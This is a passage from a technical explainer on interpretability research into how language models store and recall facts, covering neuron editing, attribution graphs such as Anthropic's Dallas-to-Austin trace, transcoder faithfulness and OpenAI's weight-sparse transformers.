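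They also found that changing the neurons rarely changed the answer. In their grammar tests, BERT switched to the wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, they cite earlier tests on two larger models, where the same kind of edit succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time. The neurons influence the probabilities, but the rest of the network usually still determines the answer.

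Niu and colleagues extend the criticism to the rank-one edit. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a "toothache", but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This is a fair test of whether an edit changed a fact or a phrase. In a second test, they edited the model to write "the authors near the taxi drivers is" and found that sentences about pilots kept the correct verb. This test is less fair because a rank-one edit is supposed to leave other subjects alone.

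How much this matters depends partly on what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues require a fact to hold in both directions and under synonyms before they call it knowledge, and few edits achieve this. Someone who only wants to know which neurons contribute to "Dublin" can accept their results and still use the method, but should expect those neurons to contribute to other words that occur in similar places.

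### Counting the components behind one prediction

Dai and colleagues fixed the number of neurons roughly in advance. In a September 2026 preprint, Oskin tried to measure that number in a model he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture. He counts two kinds of component, MLP neurons and attention channels. A channel is one of the 64 numbers that an attention head collects from other positions. Like a neuron's activation, it multiplies a fixed write vector. The model has 46,080 of these components.

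The components' positive and negative contributions to the predicted token's logit add up to a net total. To count how many components carry 90 percent of a prediction, one has to decide what the 90 percent refers to. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- Four neurons contribute 3, 3, 2 and 2 to the logit.
- Another 500 components contribute 0.1 each.
- A further 500 contribute −0.1 each.

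The two large groups cancel, so the net total is 10, and the four neurons are enough to reach 90 percent of it, or 9. But many researchers add up absolute values instead. The total for the same network is then 110, and reaching 90 percent of it, or 99, takes 894 components. If one counts only the positive contributions, the total is 60, and reaching 90 percent of it takes 444 components.

Across 115 predictions by Oskin's model, the median number of components needed to reach 90 percent of the total was 53 using the net total, 11,974 using positive contributions and 23,971 using absolute values. The cut-off matters much less than the choice of total, since raising it to 99 percent increases the net count by about a fifth. The model gave all these predictions a probability of at least 0.3, and less confident predictions involve more components.

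The net count does not show that the other 46,027 components are irrelevant. In the example, 90 of the small positive contributions would also add up to 9. It is reasonable for Oskin to start with the largest components, but only an intervention can show whether they produce the answer.

Oskin found no sign that the negative contributions belong to a mechanism for suppressing wrong answers. The test compared pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different predictions. The losing token lost because the winner received a stronger push, and its own net push was still positive in at least 95 percent of pairs. The negative contributions to it were no different from those to any other token.

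### Removing 13 components, or keeping only 8

Oskin then removed components at the position of the prediction, starting with the largest contributor, until the model's answer changed. He had to remove a median of 13, excluding predictions that never changed when he removed components in this order. Removing as many as 128 random components changed the answer at most 5 percent of the time. The target logit fell by only about half as much as the contributions predict, because the remaining components partly made up for the loss.

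He also looked for a small set of components that could produce the answer without the others. He set every other neuron and channel at that position to zero and let the rest recompute their activations. If the model no longer gave the same token, the search found a component in the set that had lost its input and restored the components that supply that input. Once the model gave the original token again, the search removed every component that wasn't needed to produce it.

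The median size of the final set was 8. Random sets of the same size never produced the answer in 115 predictions, and the largest contributors produced it only 7 percent of the time. The largest contributors do badly alone because they are mostly in late layers and need input from smaller ones. Oskin had already excluded the 12 percent of predictions where the model gave the right token even with everything at that position set to zero.

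More than one set of components can produce the same answer, which is why 8 can be enough even though the answer survives the loss of 12. When Oskin started the search from random components, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of about the same size, but the sets were often different. About half of the pairs of sets shared at least half of their members, and a fifth shared none. Finding a sufficient set therefore doesn't show that the model normally relies only on that set.

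The figure of 8 has other conditions attached:

- It applies to one position. The rest of the prompt is processed normally, and attention channels in the set can copy information from it. If the model had already recalled a fact at the subject's last token, the set might only have to fetch it.
- The search checks at every step whether the known answer has returned. It can show that a small set exists, but it can't predict what the model will answer.
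- The number depends on the search. A simpler search on a different selection of predictions gave a median of 16. Replacing the removed components with a typical output for that layer, instead of zero, gave 18.

In twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters, all trained by other people, the sets had between 2 and 16 members. None of these predictions was chosen to test factual recall. In one of Oskin's examples, a passage about the footballer Franck Ribéry ends with "then you just", and 18 components are enough to produce "have".

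### What the neurons respond to and write

A small set is more useful if we know what its members do. Oskin named components by collecting the predictions they contributed to most. Using 1.5 million predictions and the top 20 contributors to each, he could name 48 percent of the components. The names are mostly grammatical, such as negated auxiliary verbs, first names or units of measurement. Only one component in a thousand promoted a single token. A neuron that helps produce "Seattle" probably promotes a group of similar tokens, and the combined output of many such neurons determines the city.

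He tested the names by deleting components. Removing a component credited with less than 5 percent of the push towards a token lowered that token's logit by about a third of a point, while removing one credited with more than 15 percent lowered it by over two points. He also tested the names by multiplying a component's activation by four. In 97 percent of 360 trials, this raised the tokens in the component's own name more than those in the names of other components.

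It was harder to tell from the weights which tokens make a neuron fire. Oskin averaged the input that each layer's MLP receives when a given token is at the current position, then compared these averages with the neuron's input weights. When picking the eight of 512 candidate tokens that activate a neuron most strongly, the method was right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent by chance. When picking 256, it did worse than chance.

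He traces this to GELU, the function φ in GPT-2's neurons. GELU rises over most of its range, but it dips slightly below zero and reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75. When the input to φ is below that value, a better match between the neuron's input and w lowers the activation, which reverses the order of the tokens. About 60 percent of the inputs to φ were in this range. With functions that always rise, the weights predicted the order almost perfectly. But a neuron with a sigmoid or softplus function never switches off completely, so an association written into it affects every position and needs a further correction.

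### Writing "after A, say B" into a spare neuron

To install an association, Oskin picks two common tokens at random, A and B, and makes the model say B after A. He needs a neuron, a key and a value:

- **The neuron** is the one with the lowest activation over a large sample of text, so overwriting it destroys little.
- **The key** is the average input to that layer's MLP when A is the current token, minus the average over many other tokens. It becomes the neuron's input weights, w.
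- **The value** is the unembedding vector of B minus the average unembedding vector. It becomes the neuron's write vector, c, multiplied by a chosen strength.

This is the same design as the neuron for "Ada born-in" in the one-layer example, except that the model around it is already trained. Dai and colleagues had also written the new answer into a neuron's write vector, but they looked for neurons that already took part in the old fact. Oskin picks an unused neuron and needs neither gradients nor tracing.

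He tried seven pairs of tokens, in all twelve layers and at seven strengths, and did the same with attention channels. The table shows the weakest strength that worked for each. The loss is measured on other text.

| Where | Strength | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | – | 3.173 |
| Neuron | 1 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 3.181 |
| Attention channel | 8 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1,142 | 3.501 |

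Editing a neuron made B the model's top prediction after A, had little effect on predictions of B elsewhere, and raised the loss by 0.25 percent. The edit needed eight times the strength in an attention channel and raised the loss by 10 percent. A neuron takes input only from the current position, while an attention channel averages over several positions, which dilutes the signal from A.

Oskin also counted how often the edit met three conditions together: B reached the top ten after A, B did not become more likely elsewhere, and the loss rose by no more than 10 percent. By this standard, 32 percent of edits to neurons and 10 percent of edits to attention channels succeeded. Even the figure for neurons looks low compared with the results in the table, probably because it includes edits at strengths that were much too high. At a strength of 16, the edit raised the loss by half.

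The claim that such an edit raises the loss a fortieth as much as a rank-one update applies to a simplified update, which uses the same ready-made value and only has to bring B into the top ten. When gradient descent found the value, as in ROME, the update made B the first choice but raised the loss by 0.611. However, Oskin tested both on his own task, while ROME was designed for names of several tokens and for rewordings.

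"After A, say B" is also much less than a fact, because it doesn't specify how A and B are related. A neuron that adds "Denver" after "Needle" would do so whether the sentence is about the tower's city, its height or a sewing kit. Oskin did not test real facts, rewordings or similar subjects, and all these results come from one author and mostly from one small model. They show that a single neuron can hold an association between two tokens, but not that models store their own facts this way.

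A two-part version comes closer to factual recall. Oskin set up an attention channel in layer 8 that marks positions when a chosen token has occurred earlier, and a neuron in layer 10 that reads the mark and writes the answer. In one case, the chosen token was "did" and the answer was "good". The answer rose from rank 920 to rank 3 where the mark was present and stayed near rank 1,800 elsewhere. In 54 percent of the 24 token combinations tested, the answer reached the top ten without raising the loss by more than 10 percent. The marks were random directions, so there was no reason to expect the model's existing components to respond to them.

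### Neurons in a current model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied neurons in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

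Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these MLPs on every run, which raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the few occasions when it fires strongly. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, and a fact that rarely comes up hardly affects it, so this result doesn't show how many facts the model lost.

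They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations into modes, each with its own role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. An AI agent ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it, which the team tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes this fairly easy. A description that says "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also fires on Wyoming.
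- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. When the neuron fires strongly, putting these estimates in place of the real activations repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

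The second test is the most relevant to tracing because it checks the description against what the rest of the network requires from the neuron. The third shows that the description captures something that makes the neuron fire, but the description may miss other causes.

Tigges and colleagues give the example of a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado mode". A researcher who changed this neuron's write vector to edit a fact about Colorado might also change what the model writes about tornadoes, and a test on other facts about Colorado would not reveal this side effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles. Their three tests concern reading neurons, and none involves rewriting a fact.

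### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

The paper accompanies an October 15 essay by Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. This evidence had led many of them to believe in superposition. His main example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

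For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. It estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, this figure does not measure the same thing as the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in a 2023 OpenAI project, although many readers compared the two. The old figure is for whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the new one is for poles in a much newer model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 percent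 of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four points, so the larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning.

Some reactions to the essay were ecstatic, and one OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was also hopeful, but warned that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them. Neel Nanda, whose team had given up on the athlete lookup, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning.

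Nanda also worries that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have not missed something. For example, the main function of his team's baseball neuron was fairly clear, but it also fired on the heading "External Links".

Neurons can be useful for tracing even when they have no simple description. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions. They also built a circuit-tracing method that works on neurons directly, so researchers don't have to worry about whether an auxiliary network represents the model correctly.

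## The capital of the state containing Dallas

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic used features instead of neurons to trace how one of its models completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Nanda and colleagues had suggested that a memorised fact has no intermediate results for researchers to find. A model that combines two facts should have one, in this case Texas, which the prompt never mentions. The model could instead have memorised the answer to the whole question.

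The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is not small. Anthropic released it in October 2024 as its lightweight production model and has not published its size or weights. Other researchers have since applied the same method to GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters.

### Features and the networks that find them

A feature is a direction in activation space that is active on inputs sharing some recognisable property, such as a mention of Texas. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the networks that find features as sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary takes an activation vector h and computes

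z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and f sets negative values to zero. The matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the output when it is active. This is the same arithmetic as in an MLP, with features in place of neurons. But z is often at least 32 times as long as h, and training penalises the dictionary for having many features active at once. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They name them after training by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens it makes more probable.

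There are three common types of dictionary, which differ in what they have to produce:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces the vector it received.
- A per-layer transcoder receives the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output.
- A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones.

An SAE can show that an activation contains "Texas", but not how the model computed it. To connect a feature before an MLP with one after it, a researcher has to trace the connection through the MLP's neurons, and that connection changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its features connect directly. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used per-layer transcoders for this reason in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

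Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter because they can learn a feature once and let it write to several layers. Consecutive layers often strengthen the same feature, and per-layer transcoders need a separate copy of it in each layer.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method. For one prompt and one answer, it goes roughly like this:

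1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction.
3. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the real output and the prediction. These differences become error nodes in the graph, and nobody can interpret them.
4. Freeze the attention weights, and the rescaling before each layer, at the values they had in the original run.
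5. Calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of every later feature and to the logits.
6. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least, and group the remaining features by hand.

Step 3 is necessary because the transcoder is not very accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested step 2 alone on a smaller, 18-layer research model, using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The most probable token stayed the same in only about half of cases. After steps 3 and 4, the output matches exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

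Because step 4 fixes attention and rescaling, a feature's input is a sum of contributions, each equal to the activation of an earlier node times a constant. In an invented example, a feature promoting "Austin" might receive 3.0 from features for Texas, 1.5 from features for naming a capital, 0.9 from features for Dallas and −0.4 from error nodes. Its input is then 5.0, and the graph shows where all of it came from.

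Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what an attention head copied, but not why the head attended to that position. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" seems to have almost no influence. They think it mostly affects where the heads attend. Geva and colleagues found that, when a model recalls a fact, heads use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject. If the relation works by changing where the heads attend, the graph won't show that effect.

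Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. This still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes. Doing this by hand requires considerable judgement.

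### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the Dallas prompt. The researchers grouped several features that responded to different Texas-related contexts as "Texas". Other features responded to the idea of a capital, some in several languages. A feature's label can depend on the prompt. One feature was active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in a group called "say Austin" because its main effect on this prompt was to promote the word "Austin".

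The simplified graph has these connections:

- The Dallas features, with some help from features for "state", activate the Texas features.
- The capital features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general.
- The Texas and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group.
- A weaker route, which the researchers call a shortcut, runs from Dallas straight to "say Austin".

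The graph contains both the two-step route and something like a memorised answer. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, setting the group's activations to minus two times their normal values, and measured the model's answer. Without any suppression, "Austin" had a probability of 98 percent.

When the Dallas features were suppressed, the model's most probable answers were "Albany", at 34 percent, and "Sacramento", at 33 percent. Both are state capitals, but the information about which state was apparently lost. Suppressing the capital features made "Texas" the most probable answer. Suppressing either the Texas features or the "say a capital" features reduced the probability of "Austin" to 6 percent or less. Suppressing the "state" features had little effect, leaving "Austin" at 91 percent.

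They then replaced Texas. A similar prompt about Oakland activates features for California, so they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

| Replacement for Texas | City in the other prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
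| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is the best evidence for the two-step route. The prompt still named Dallas, and the Dallas features were still active, yet the model gave the capital of whichever place the researchers had inserted. A model that had only memorised the answer to the whole question would be unlikely to do that.

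The strength of the interventions is a weakness of these experiments. Replacements that were not US states had to be eight times as strong as normal, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they fit less naturally into this circuit. Suppressing a feature to minus two times its normal value also does more than remove it. The experiments show that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much of the original 98 percent came through them rather than through the shortcut.

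Changes in the model's answer are also better evidence for the graph than changes in other features. To alter a feature that writes to many layers, the researchers hold all activations before a chosen layer at fixed values. Some of the predicted effects on features in those layers will then appear even if the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on the model's answer.

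Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADAG* that their earlier work found a very similar circuit in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the state first and its capital second. They had traced the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so a faulty transcoder could not have created the Texas step there.

### Known names and invented answers

Lindsey and colleagues also studied why the model sometimes makes up facts. It correctly answers which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers invented, it responds that it doesn't know.

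Lindsey and colleagues found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress that group and let the model reply. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Michael Batkin, the model said that he played chess. The activation removed what was stopping the model from guessing, but added no information about him. Suppressing the same features made the model more likely to decline to answer.

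This can also go wrong without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. It seems to have recognised his name well enough to activate the "known answer" features, even though it could not recall a paper. Recognising a subject and recalling a fact about it are therefore at least partly separate, and a wrong answer does not always mean the model has stored a wrong fact.

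### Repeating the method on small models

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these are success stories. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Outsiders cannot check that estimate without access to the model.

They can use the method on other models, however. Hanna and colleagues published circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics card. The user supplies a prompt, and the library traces back from the ten most probable next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95 percent of the probability. One of their examples is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", almost the same prompt that the Google DeepMind team had used. The website Neuronpedia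 lets people use the same tool without programming. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a version that includes attention.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer entirely through features. The completeness score is less strict and measures the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs. The best scored 0.617 on replacement, which means more than a third of the influence passed through error nodes, and 0.902 on completeness.

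Grouping the features is slow and subjective, so Birardi and Paulo (2025) tried to automate it in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and used the Dallas prompt as an example. In their method, a language model writes four or five prompts with the same structure but different places or relations. Fixed rules then group the features that respond to these prompts in the same way.

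Changing a single feature is usually not enough to edit a fact. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) removed features one at a time from circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Most removals had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama made any difference on their own. Lindsey and colleagues had changed whole groups of features, which probably helps explain why their interventions worked.

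Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests GPT-2 small on arithmetic instead of a fact. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, so Goodfire could compare the graph with a partly known mechanism.

Its transcoder had 589,824 features. Each has a separate write vector for every layer from its own onwards, bringing the total to about 3.4 billion parameters, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small has. Barez and colleagues note that the parameter count grows with the square of the model's depth. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the most probable token stayed the same 59 percent of the time. That is close to Anthropic's 50 percent, though the tests used different text.

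The graph did contain features that respond before larger numbers in a sequence, and one of them also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But the features split the task differently from the neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire had selected the features using one prompt, which favours those that happen to work near 11. The result suggests that a graph can explain one prompt without showing the general rule behind it.

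### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) combined attribution graphs with the editing method MEMIT. They built a graph for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in Gemma-2-2B, edited the model's weights to place the tower in Rome, and built a second graph for the same prompt with the same transcoder. They then looked for features whose activation had changed.

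Each feature's score at each token position is the change in its activation divided by the larger of its activations before and after the edit. A drop from 4 to 1 gives −0.75. A drop from 4 to 0 gives −1, and the feature counts as having disappeared. A feature inactive before the edit and active after it scores 1 and counts as having appeared.

The features that had changed most were easy to recognise. Those that disappeared included one that promoted French words and one that responded to the Louvre. Those that appeared included features for Rome, Roman antiquity and the papacy. The edit had evidently added associations with Rome as well as its name, much as editing GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland had made it mention Loch Lomond.

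Many new features appeared at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", in layers 7 to 10. MEMIT had written to layers 3 to 10 at that token, so the features' location shows where the edit went, not where the model had stored Paris. Some features also appeared after a dozen unrelated edits and had no recognisable meaning. Friedman and Song suspect that these are traces of the editing method and advise readers to discount them.

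Listing every changed feature produces far too many. Across 500 edits, features that appeared after the edit made up 94 percent of the edited graph. Friedman and Song measured how much features changed on prompts about similar subjects, which the edit was not meant to affect, and kept only those that changed more than 99 percent of features did on those prompts. This left 14 percent of the graph for the new answer and 3 percent for the old one.

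They tested their selection on 24 edits by changing features in the unedited model, this time without that filter. Activating the top 5 percent of features that had appeared raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. Suppressing the selected features lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, barely more than the 41.3 for the most influential ones. With the filter, choosing by influence alone did better. So comparing graphs helps to find the features that produce the new fact, but adds little for tracing the original one.

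The transcoder also describes the edited model less well because it was trained on the unedited one. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on similar subjects. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not help. Some of what the edit changed must be hidden in the error nodes.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A more general objection is that cross-layer transcoders may leave out intermediate steps even when they predict the MLPs perfectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a network small enough to write by hand. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1, and it has to compute whether a ≠ b and c ≠ d are both true.

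The first layer has four neurons, which compute max(0, a − b − 1), max(0, b − a − 1) and the same for c and d. If a is 1 and b is −1, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0. If a and b are equal, both give 0. The second layer adds up all four results, subtracts 1 and sets negative values to zero, so it gives 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The network needs two steps, and the second uses the result of the first.

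Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder learned a feature for the second step. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but had no active features in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, and these features wrote the results of both layers directly. Anyone reading its graph would conclude that the network does everything in one step.

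The training penalty is lower when an early feature writes the final result than when another feature is added for the intermediate step. In Anthropic's version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of its write vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two features that each write such a vector to one layer have a total length of 2. For nine layers, the lengths are 3 for one feature and 9 for nine features. These figures leave out the penalty's flattening of large values.

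Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while a per-layer transcoder with matched training spread them evenly. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. The Gemma comparison is weaker because its transcoders came from different research groups and may differ in other ways.

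The per-layer and cross-layer graphs also differ on how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with others that promote forms of "sell". The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 other texts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model write "selling". Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, and that the per-layer transcoder could be the one that is wrong.

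Anthropic's researchers had already recognised the general problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an indirect connection in the graph may not exist in the real model. In July 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published its own toy example, in which a transcoder must imitate a network that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, but a transcoder can reproduce the network's outputs by a different mechanism.

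One reader of Lange and colleagues' post argued that an unfaithful circuit only matters if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on numbers other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues liked the test, but replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still be different. Another reader thought the licence example showed only that one transcoder had missed one feature. A third had tried the remedy Lange and colleagues considered most promising, which is to penalise a feature separately for each layer it writes to. On Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. The experiment was informal, but it suggests that the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

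The bias tends to remove intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have created the Texas features in the Dallas graph, and the replacement experiments support those features independently. The direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" is more doubtful. A cross-layer transcoder would produce such a connection if it had merged part of the two-step route into a single step, and Lindsey and colleagues' experiments did not test the connection separately.

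## Transformers trained with few connections

The attribution graph for Dallas describes a transcoder trained to imitate the model, and the transcoder may skip steps that the model takes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided this problem by changing the model itself. They trained transformers with nearly all weights at zero, so that a person can follow the few remaining connections. They could explain some small circuits almost completely. But the models take a lot of compute to train, and the researchers trained them only on Python code.

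### Training and pruning

In GPT-2 small, every neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, who call these entries channels, each neuron connects to only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favours keeping each concept in one or a few channels.

After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zero weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The software starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Gao and colleagues also set the smaller activations to zero at many places in the network, usually keeping the largest quarter.

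They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. To find the circuit for a task, they divided the network into nodes. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so a neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

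The pruning method learns an on-off switch for every node, using gradient descent to balance accuracy on the task against the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. Gao and colleagues kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They also rescaled the pruned model's final logits, but say it is unclear whether this is justified.

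They compared a sparse model with a dense (ordinary) one that predicts code equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. The circuits also passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. The model still performed well when every node outside the circuit was fixed at its average value, but its performance collapsed when only the circuit's nodes were fixed at their averages.

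### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, removing leftover nodes by hand and checking what the others did. The simplest circuit closes a string in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One is positive for either kind of quote and so detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
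2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 looks for the opening quote. It uses the first neuron's signal as the key, which determines where it attends, and the second neuron's signal as the value, which it copies.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens each get 0. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the opening quote gets 148/158, or 94 percent, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.94 or −0.94. A positive number raises the logit of the double quote, and a negative one raises that of the single quote.

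This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

### Counting brackets, and how to fool the circuit

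Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model seems to do this by calculating an average:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which mark the position as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens so far and averages these marks. It writes the result to a channel that represents how deeply nested the list is.
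3. A head in layer 4 compares this number with a threshold. Above the threshold, it promotes the double closing bracket.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model will probably close only one. Stray brackets will probably cause the opposite mistake. A flat list has one opening bracket, but two more in a comment above it would give 3 among 15 tokens, or 0.2 again, and the model would close two brackets instead of one.

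Gao and colleagues found that unmatched brackets in a comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and that long nested lists made the complete, unpruned model close with only one bracket. The errors on long lists closely followed the nesting channel's activation. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, though this doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

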